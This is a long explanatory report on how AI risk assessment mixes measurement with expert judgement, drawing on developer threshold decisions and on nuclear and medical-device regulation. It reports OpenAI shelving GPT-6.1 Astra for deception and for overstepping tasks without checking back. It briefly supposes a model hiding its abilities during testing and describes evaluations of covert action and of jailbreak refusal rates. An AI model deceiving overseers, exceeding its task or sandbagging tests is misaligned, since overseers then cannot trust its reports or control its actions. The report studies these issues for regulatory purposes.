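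Lohn calls the first of these limits *belief*, meaning the strength of the evidence for something, and the second *plausibility*, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. Here belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between them measures ignorance. To apply this to AI, an expert divides 100% among evidence that a harm will happen, evidence that it won't, and ignorance.

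Two experts who both put the chance of harm at 25% may mean very different things. One may have strong evidence on both sides and assign 25% of their belief to "yes", 75% to "no" and 0% to "don't know". The other may have almost no evidence and assign 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, which also gives 25% because the little evidence there is favours "no" by three to one. The first expert considers the harm mostly implausible, while the second considers it entirely plausible but has hardly any evidence that it will happen. A regulator could reasonably act on the first answer and order tests after the second.

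An analyst can also discount an expert's answer for limited knowledge. In Lohn's example, an expert gives 20% for a catastrophe and 80% against, but the analyst considers the expert only 30% reliable. The figures become 6% for, 24% against and 70% ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe is then 6% and its plausibility is 76%. The 30% is another judgement, and it has a large effect on the result.

Combining the judgements of experts who disagree can hide their disagreement. Suppose one expert assigns 60% to a material increase in risk, 10% to no material increase and 30% to ignorance, while another assigns 10%, 60% and 30%. The usual formula, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, multiplies the experts' figures, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. The result is 43% for a material increase, 43% against and 14% for ignorance, so the apparent uncertainty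 has roughly halved even though the experts disagree. The formula discarded 37% of the total as contradiction, and the regulator should either report that figure next to the result or report the two experts' answers separately.

Belief and plausibility also don't determine what a regulator should do. Given a belief of 6% and a plausibility of 76%, one official could argue that the case for action is weak, and another that nobody has ruled out the danger. Lohn's proposal is most useful as two extra questions for any expert who offers a probability: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The questions take a minute to ask, and the answers show whether a measurement could change the expert's mind.

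### False precision, multiplied errors and missing scenarios

A common objection to all of these calculations is that they make guesses look like measurements. For example, a table of SaferAI's simulated estimates gives the most likely yearly loss from ransomware to a hundredth of a cent, beside a range whose top is nearly 200 times its bottom. Someone who copies only the most likely figure into a briefing will mislead the reader.

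The usual reply to the charge of false precision is that words such as "significant" hide the same ignorance and are harder to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly statistics show no change, its makers have to revisit their assumptions. SaferAI's model predicts that ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a test built from real software flaws, and SaferAI expects security companies to notice the increase. SaferAI had not checked its models against incident data when it published them, so being easier to disprove is for now an advantage only in principle. Rounding estimates to one significant figure and always printing the range would remove much of the false precision with no drawback.

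Errors can also multiply. If an analyst overestimates each of nine steps by 10%, the total is about 2.4 times what it should be. Independent errors partly cancel, so if four steps are each uncertain by a factor of two, the total is uncertain by a factor of about four. But if all four are wrong in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of 16. A model that hides its abilities during testing would cause this kind of shared error, because every estimate that relies on its scores would be too low.

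Comparing risk with and without the change removes some of these errors. If there are 30 ransomware groups instead of ten, SaferAI's baseline is a third of what it should be, but so is its figure for the risk with AI, and the ratio between them doesn't change. That ratio helps a regulator who has to decide whether risk has doubled, but not one whose law sets a threshold in dollars or deaths. The comparison also can't correct mistakes about the effect of AI itself.

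The factors can also affect each other. More criminals will probably try an attack once it succeeds more often, and SaferAI's method does not model this link. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 10 groups and a 5% success rate and the other with 30 groups and a 15% success rate. Multiplying the averages (20 groups and 10%) gives two successes for each round of attacks, but the true average is 2.5 because the high numbers occur together. SaferAI also assumes that defenders do not respond to AI and that attackers get past every safeguard. Both assumptions push its estimates up, and nobody knows whether they outweigh the underestimate from ignoring the link.

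Missing scenarios are the most serious problem, because nothing in the calculation reveals them. SaferAI counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method before settling on nine scenarios. It chose them mainly from attacks that already happen, and acknowledges that this works poorly for new attacks. If nobody currently attempts an attack, the baseline number of attackers is zero, so multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

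One remedy is to ask the experts to estimate the total risk as well as each step. When they estimate the total, they can allow for routes to harm that nobody has written down, although each expert may be picturing a different attack. If the steps add up to $100 million a year and the panel's direct estimate is $500 million, the organisers can ask what accounts for the other $400 million. The experts may name a scenario that belongs in the model, or realise they had no particular reason for the higher figure.

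Another approach is to base only part of the decision on the calculation. Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries, including aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine risk estimates with fixed requirements for the outcomes they consider unacceptable. One such requirement could be that no developer may publish the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks without help. A regulator could enforce this rule after a test, without knowing how many criminals would download the model or what they would attack.

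## How have AI developers weighed the two for their own models?

AI's closest equivalent to such fixed requirements is a set of thresholds that developers wrote for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a policy that names the abilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Employees test each new model, and the company's leaders decide whether it has crossed a threshold. Regulators mostly see the reasoning afterwards, in a risk report or in the *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests.

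### Safeguards against an ability nobody had demonstrated

Anthropic's policy requires a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The safeguards make a model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff began preparing the safeguards before any model needed them because they expected one soon might.

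Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get them. In a trial before the release, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25% of the marks and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic gave both averages a margin of 13 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, the true ratio could be between about 1.4 and 4.4.

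The trial could not show how much help is "significant", or how many more attacks would succeed if the plans were better. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Because the measurements raised a reasonable doubt about Opus 4, they followed a rule for such cases and applied the stronger safeguards. The Anthropic system card records that they kept the lower level for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with Opus 4.

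OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It classed the system as "High" for biological risk, a rating meant for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution. A committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends such ratings, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to adopt them.

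A regulator shouldn't treat either decision as proof of uplift, since neither company claimed to have found it. Both companies could add filters and still sell the product, so these cases don't show what they would do if caution were expensive. Their judgement would face a much harder test if they could resolve a doubt only by withholding a model.

### When the tests run out

Anthropic also has thresholds for models that could speed up AI research itself, perhaps faster than anyone could keep the results safe. For some years it could rule out this danger because its models scored low on research tasks. The company had set scores below which it planned to rule the danger out easily. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those scores by November 2025, so Anthropic relied more on its employees' opinions.

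Anthropic surveyed 18 of the heaviest internal users of Opus 4.5. None thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher who worked remotely. This is weak evidence even about opinion within the company. If 15% of comparable employees believed the model could do this, a sample of 18 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The survey also can't correct an error that most of the staff share.

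By contrast, the same employees estimated large gains in their own productivity. The median was a doubling and the average was more than a tripling. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, wunan, quoted a thread's argument that, with models already scoring near the maximum on the research tests, such numbers did very little to rule out a dramatic acceleration. wunan didn't believe the numbers, because the programmers in METR's 2025 trial had thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. Both reactions are reasonable, and both count against using the survey to reassure a regulator. If the estimates are accurate, research may already be much faster, and if they are inflated, the same employees may also be poor judges of whether a model could replace a colleague.

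Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview used a similar mixture: task scores, another staff survey and examples of the model falling short of the company's scientists and engineers. The examples are useful because a specialist can see what went wrong. But the people who chose them were also employees, and a few failures can't show how often a model succeeds.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with this danger, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing may have affected the answers. It also found that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A model that could not replace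 any single employee might still make all of them twice as fast, and asking staff only about replacement would not reveal this.

By the summer, the argument was about the size of the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described it as substantial but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR had read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

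The data didn't justify such a sharp line at two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic and METR had seen much of the same evidence and differed mainly over how to describe a number so close to the line.

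METR's own estimate also mixed measurement with judgement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR then guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain.

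That guess could decide whether the answer reaches two. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8. If AI caused all of it, the figure is 2. No benchmark can separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff or computing power, so even an outside evaluator with very good access had to use judgement to estimate AI's share.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

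In hacking, a tester can still watch a model break into a computer system. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

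Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI examined all the public evidence it could find. It concluded that the jump in Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working exploits was real and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

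Project Glasswing had produced a surge of newly reported software flaws, but its members had also spent far more looking for them. If a programme spends ten times as much and finds ten times as many flaws, the new model may have added nothing. To measure the model's contribution, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and software. Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them matters for a risk model, because a criminal who can exploit flaws but not find them still depends on flaws that others have found.

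The tests showed that the model had become better at exploitation, and outsiders could partly confirm this. Anthropic made its own judgement about whether a general release would help attackers more than defenders. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a narrower group. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model. By then it was relying on Fable 5's added safeguards, which pass some requests to a weaker model, so it was judging how well the safeguards would work rather than what the model could do.

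OpenAI went through a similar sequence faster with its Astra model. On August 7 it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "Critical" hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra did have "Critical" hacking abilities.

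OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company kept testing Astra after the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so its staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this test, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then directed it at a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control.

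A model can reach the Critical threshold by developing working exploits, without human help, for unknown flaws of every severity in *many* hardened critical systems. OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so extending them to "many" systems was a judgement, though probably a safe one. A working exploit is unusually good evidence because anyone with the same software can run it. The experts here were producing measurements, and the result depended much less on their opinions than a staff survey does.

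OpenAI had a harder judgement to make about whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor 59%. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 attempts would get help from Astra at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has filters, account checks and monitoring, so the true figure is probably much lower, but nobody can calculate it from the published results. OpenAI's statement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is its staff's judgement of their own product.

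The two companies also drew different conclusions from a similar situation. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI pausing some work on models days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough to continue. Both companies were expected to sell shares to the public soon. Their models and safeguards differed, so they could both have been right, but a regulator could not have told from the announcements whether the companies differed more in their evidence or in how cautious they were.

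### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than the previous Astra on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the limits of an assigned task and one of whether it honestly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

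Measurement did more to settle this case than it did in any of the others. OpenAI had already accepted the earlier model, and the new one did worse on the same tests, so the company did not need to estimate how many people a deceptive model would harm. A bad result is also easier to believe than a good one here, because a model is more likely to fake honesty than dishonesty.

The threshold still depended on judgement, and comparing a new model with the old one is less reliable for showing that risk has not risen. Suppose the new model oversteps its instructions as often as the old one, say once in 1,000 tasks, but can do much more damage when it does. It would pass a rule that only requires the rate not to get worse, even though the risk had increased.

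Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This is hard to dispute on the evidence of these cases. OpenAI chose the tests, set the passing threshold, ran the evaluation and made the decision. If it had set the threshold slightly lower, the public might have learned only that a new model had passed its safety tests.

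### The case against self-assessment, and the reply

As models approach the maximum score on tests, the decision depends more on the judgement of people whose employer wants to release the model. Even if they are honest, they may find it easier to see a model's remaining weaknesses than to conclude that it has become dangerous. The developer also sets the thresholds the model is judged against. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it applied the third level to Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not publicly defined the fourth, though it announced that Opus 4 did not need the fourth level. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was out of date and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

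Developers can reply that their judgement has repeatedly gone against their commercial interest. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed one Astra model and abandoned another. These decisions are evidence of good faith, but they are a biased sample, because decisions to hold a model back make the news, while a mistaken release is hard to recognise until something goes wrong.

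Anthropic separately addresses the complaint that outsiders can't check its reasoning. In *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), it says that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore proposes to let independent evaluators see the information and tell the public what they conclude.

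### What the embedded assessors can and cannot publish

Outsiders had already contributed measurements. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 acknowledges help from the Center for AI Safety with a virology test. The assessors who were announced in October and November 2026 work inside the companies and can also examine how employees interpret the results.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given a team of six from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. METR staff had been at the company since August, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

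The first results show that even narrow redactions can remove much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that they could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

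Because of those redactions, a regulator reading the assessment is in effect relying on expert judgement. The redacted benchmark results are measured evidence to METR and Anthropic, but nobody else can see them, so other readers have to trust METR's account. METR's experts have much less at stake than Anthropic's employees, which makes their judgement a considerable improvement on a staff survey. It also came late, since METR published its view of the July models in November.

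OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different tasks and terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. |
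| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some. |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and error, with a further test of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities, but only within the run and the access agreed. |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. |

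Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), treats its right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a tighter restriction on Transluce, which will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of its findings. If OpenAI shelved a model like GPT-6.1 Astra before release but kept using it internally, the public would therefore learn nothing about it from Transluce.

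Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the terms fall short. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

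All four assessments deal with how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. The bigger gap for a regulator is that none covers whether a model helps novices with biological weapons, so the judgement behind OpenAI's biological ratings remains its own. Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which helped to make the virology test, but gives it less access than it gives METR.

An agency with the power to demand documents could overcome some of these limits by asking Anthropic for the evidence that METR had to leave out and having its own specialists read it in confidence. METR has published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so the agency would know what to ask for.

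## How do nuclear, medical-device and climate assessments weigh data against judgement?

Regulators had to judge changes to complicated technology long before AI. US nuclear and medical-device regulators have written rules for deciding when a change needs a new review, and those rules combine measurements with judgement in different ways. Climate scientists assess risks without approving changes, and they have had to report one on which specialists' judgements differed from the results of the best available models.

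### Changes that a nuclear plant can approve itself

Every nuclear plant has a safety analysis report that describes the plant's equipment, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations showing that it can. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the owner may change the plant without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change would do one of eight things listed in the rule's official online text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

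Four of the eight criteria concern the size of a risk. The owner needs permission for "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident that the report already covers, in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or in the consequences of either. The other four, which require no estimate of size, are a new type of accident, a malfunction with a new kind of result, a change to the limits on the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and a departure from the report's methods of calculation. If none of the eight applies, the owner makes the change, keeps a written evaluation and reports the change to the NRC within two years.

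The rule doesn't define "minimal", but according to NRC (1999), the commissioners wanted it to mean more than negligible. For consequences, the NRC's staff and the industry agreed that an increase is minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated radiation dose and the legal limit, and the dose stays within the NRC's guideline for that accident. If the calculated dose is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25, a change can add at most 2 rem.

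The NRC's advisory committee objected in 1999 that the choice of 10% was not sufficiently justified, and it raised the problem of successive small changes. In the example, ten changes that each used up 10% of the remaining gap would raise the dose from 5 rem to 18, unless the guideline stopped them earlier. The industry kept the test anyway, and it appears in draft guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI, 2011). The legal limit caps the total dose, but an AI rule that compared each version only with the one before it would not limit how much the risk could grow over many versions.

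### Numerical bands for the change in risk

Reactor owners who need permission for a change can support their request by calculating the added risk. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the agency treats the result. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the fuel.

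| Calculated increase per reactor per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it, normally without needing the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Would not normally consider it |

A change must also satisfy a matching set of bands, ten times stricter, for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected.

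Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner wants more time to repair a backup diesel generator while the reactor is running. The generator would be out of service for an extra 1% of the year. The plant loses power from the grid 0.03 times a year on average, and if that happens while the generator is out, the chance of core damage is one percentage point higher than it would otherwise be. The increase is

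0.03 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3 in a million per year

This falls in the middle band. If the plant's total was 30 in a million, it becomes 33, so the NRC can consider the request. If one core-damage accident in 20 leads to a large early release, the frequency of such releases rises by 0.15 in a million. That is just inside the middle band of the stricter set of limits, and the plant's total release frequency of 1.65 in a million is well below the ceiling of 10.

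The first factor comes from records of power cuts and the second from the owner's plan. The third depends partly on whether operators would restore power in time, which analysts have to estimate from simulator exercises and their own judgement. If the third factor were five percentage points instead of one, the increase would be 15 in a million and the NRC would not normally consider the change. Owners therefore have to repeat the calculation with other assumptions that specialists consider reasonable, and show that the change generally stays in the same band.

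The NRC also compares the bands with the mean of the possible values, not the most likely one, so an owner who knows less about a change is more likely to face the stricter test. If an owner's middle estimate of an increase is 0.5 in a million, with a 90% range from 0.05 to 5, the mean is about 1.3 in a million on the skewed (log-normal) distribution that analysts often use for failure rates. That moves the change up a band.

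The NRC applied the bands when it refused Duke Energy's request for two more years to comply with a fire-protection standard. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, which is critical of the agency, quotes the NRC as saying that the added risk was about four times the largest acceptable increase for a plant with very low total risk, and 40 times the largest acceptable increase for a high-risk plant. Both comparisons imply an increase of roughly 40 in a million per year.

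### What the number cannot decide

The boundaries between the bands are deliberately blurred. NRC staff treat the values as indicative, and they review a change more closely the nearer its result is to a boundary. Even a change with a low risk estimate must leave sufficient safety margins and preserve *defence in depth*, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. A reactor's layers are a robust design, systems that prevent core damage, a containment building, and arrangements for protecting people nearby.

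Defence in depth is meant to protect against accidents that nobody has thought of. A risk calculation leaves these accidents out, and the NRC accepts that it is difficult or impossible to tell how much risk is missing. The calculation also can't include the effect of a badly run organisation. The NRC could refuse an owner's proposal to rely on an excellent cooling system and neglect the containment building, even if the calculated risk was low.

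The NRC's staff and managers do this weighing themselves, and Regulatory Guide 1.174 doesn't require an expert panel. A related rule requires owners who want to relax the special requirements on less important equipment to have a panel sort the equipment by its importance to safety. Under the text in the eCFR, the panel's members must know the plant, and their expertise must cover at least risk assessment, safety analysis, operation, design engineering and system engineering. This is close to choosing experts for each step of a risk model, though the panel works for the owner.

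### The Reactor Safety Study and what followed

The NRC did not always trust such calculations. The first full calculation for American plants was the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. It put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its public summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

Critics complained that the summary made weak estimates look solid, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The Lewis group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The group still thought the method was sound and recommended using it more widely. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall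 risk figure reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The study was therefore useful for identifying which accidents mattered most, even though nobody could rely on its estimate of the total risk. A risk model for AI may likewise be more useful for identifying which step needs attention than for estimating the number of deaths.

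Later studies used judgement more openly. *Severe Accident Risks*, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, used panels of specialists to estimate quantities that experiments and computer models had not settled, such as the probability that molten fuel would break the containment building. The organisers trained the specialists to give probabilities, had them write down their reasons and averaged their answers with equal weights.

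In the late 1980s, two large studies gave very different earthquake risks for the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States. In one study, a single expert out of the five on ground shaking had a large effect on the averages. A committee under Robert Budnitz concluded in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were more procedural than scientific. It proposed four levels of study, the simplest for minor questions and the most elaborate for important and disputed ones. An AI regulator could do the same, sending a questionnaire to a few experts for a routine update and convening a full panel for a release of model weights.

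### A proposal to let plants use the numbers themselves

The 10 CFR 50.59 rule still relies heavily on engineering judgement, because in 1999 the NRC did not let owners use risk calculations to decide whether a change needed permission. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let an owner use a calculation to show that a rise in the frequency of accidents or malfunctions is minimal, if the NRC has accepted the plant's risk model in an earlier application. Owners could also continue to use judgement.

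The increase in core damage frequency would have to be below 0.5 in a million per year, which is half the upper limit of the lowest band in Regulatory Guide 1.174, and the owner of the diesel generator would still need permission.

The owner would also have to show that the change preserves safety margins and defence in depth. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports the approach but finds little guidance on how to do this. The committee says the task takes "significant qualitative judgment", which NRC staff now check when they review a request. It recommends that early audits of these self-approvals focus on that judgement. An AI rule that let developers approve their own updates below a numerical threshold could raise the same problem. The threshold would look objective, but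 developers would make the remaining judgements without prior review.

The proposal was probably still pending in December 2026. In July, the NRC's chairman said the commission would review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) describes a different rule, completed in October, as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order.

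### From reactors to AI models

The numerical bands would be hard to copy for AI because they depend on failure data. Engineers have counted how often pumps, valves and generators fail over decades of use in similar plants, but nobody has comparable counts for the steps of an AI-assisted attack.

Even nuclear regulators can't observe the small increases in risk that they regulate. If the chance of an accident at each of the roughly 95 American reactors rose by one in a million per year, we would expect one extra accident about every 10,000 years. The worldwide record is only a rough check on estimates of total risk. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That rate, one in 4,000 reactor-years, is worse than the NRC's guideline of one in 10,000, but the record mixes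 very different designs, and a single tsunami caused three of the five accidents.

A reactor also stays much the same for decades, so a detailed analysis remains useful. Analysts who spent two years on a similar analysis of an AI model would finish after its developer had replaced the model.

The biggest difference from AI is that Regulatory Guide 1.174 doesn't deal with attackers, who look for a plant's weakest point. It covers equipment failures, fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds. For sabotage, the NRC has long specified an attacker, called the *design basis threat*, whom a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and it tests the guards in mock attacks. It doesn't have to estimate how often such attackers will appear. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to show that its safeguards hold against, say, five skilled people with a month and $50,000. Someone would still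 have to judge whether real attackers might be more capable.

The parts of the nuclear rules that need no probability would transfer most easily:

- A developer could need permission for any change that creates a type of harm its last assessment did not cover, however unlikely the harm seems.
- It could also need permission to change its method of assessment. Otherwise, a company whose model did badly on one test could switch to another and report a lower risk.
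- Larger increases could be acceptable only where the total risk is low, as in the NRC's middle band.
- Developers could have to introduce a change in stages when its effects are uncertain, as the NRC expects of plant owners. This works for an online service but not for published weights.

Regulatory Guide 1.174 also restricts trading one risk against another. An owner can combine several changes in one request, but can't offset a higher risk from a fairly common event with a lower risk from a rare one, such as an earthquake. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from justifying more fraud by pointing to a small estimated fall in the risk of a pandemic. Both estimates might be made in good faith, but only the fraud estimate could be checked against records within a few years.

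### When a changed medical device needs a new review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medium-risk medical devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After clearance, the maker decides whether each change to the device needs a new submission. FDA regulation (21 CFR 807.81) requires one if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to what the device is for.

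The word "could" makes this standard stricter than the nuclear one, which depends on what a change *would* do. A believable route to harm can be enough to require a submission, even if nobody has measured any effect. In its 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change to an Existing Device*, the FDA advises makers to assess the risk first and test afterwards. If a maker judges that no submission is needed, it has to confirm that judgement with routine tests and reconsider it if a result is unexpected.

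The maker's intention also matters. A maker that changes a device to make it significantly safer or more effective probably needs a new submission, because it expects the change to have a large effect. This principle would suit AI well. A developer that trains a model specifically to be better at laboratory biology has good reason to expect a change in risk before running any tests.

Makers must compare a changed device with the version that the FDA last cleared, not just with the most recent version. This keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed within one clearance, but it doesn't prevent drift from one clearance to the next. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the claims of equivalence behind an artificial hip that its maker recalled in 2010, and found a chain of 95 devices going back more than five decades. The recalled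 hip was very different from the first device in the chain, even though each claim of equivalence may have looked reasonable.

### Agreeing on the changes in advance

These rules suit devices that change every few years, but software that learns from data can change every few weeks. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The FDA completed its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. A plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. After approval, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and each change passes the agreed tests.

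Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, provided the new version finds at least 90% of bleeds in a set of scans it has never seen. The protocol has to specify how sure the company must be. If the new version finds 465 of 500 bleeds, its score is 93% and the 95% interval starts at about 90.4%, so the company can be reasonably confident that the new version meets the standard. If it finds 93 of 100, the score is also 93%, but the interval starts at about 86%. Both results would pass if the protocol set a minimum only for the score, but the second would fail if the whole interval had to be above 90%.

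The FDA and the company still use judgement to choose the 90%, the scans and the permitted changes, but they do so before either has seen the results, so the company can't lower the standard after a disappointing test. When a manufacturer claims that another device is equivalent to this one, the law also requires a comparison with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed later under the plan. This limits the kind of drift that led to the artificial hip.

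An AI regulator could adopt most of this procedure. A developer could list the updates it expects to make in the next six months, such as longer running times or a new connection to laboratory software, and agree with the regulator on the tests and passing scores for each. An update that was not on the list, or that failed its tests, would need a full assessment. This would leave experts more time for unusual cases.

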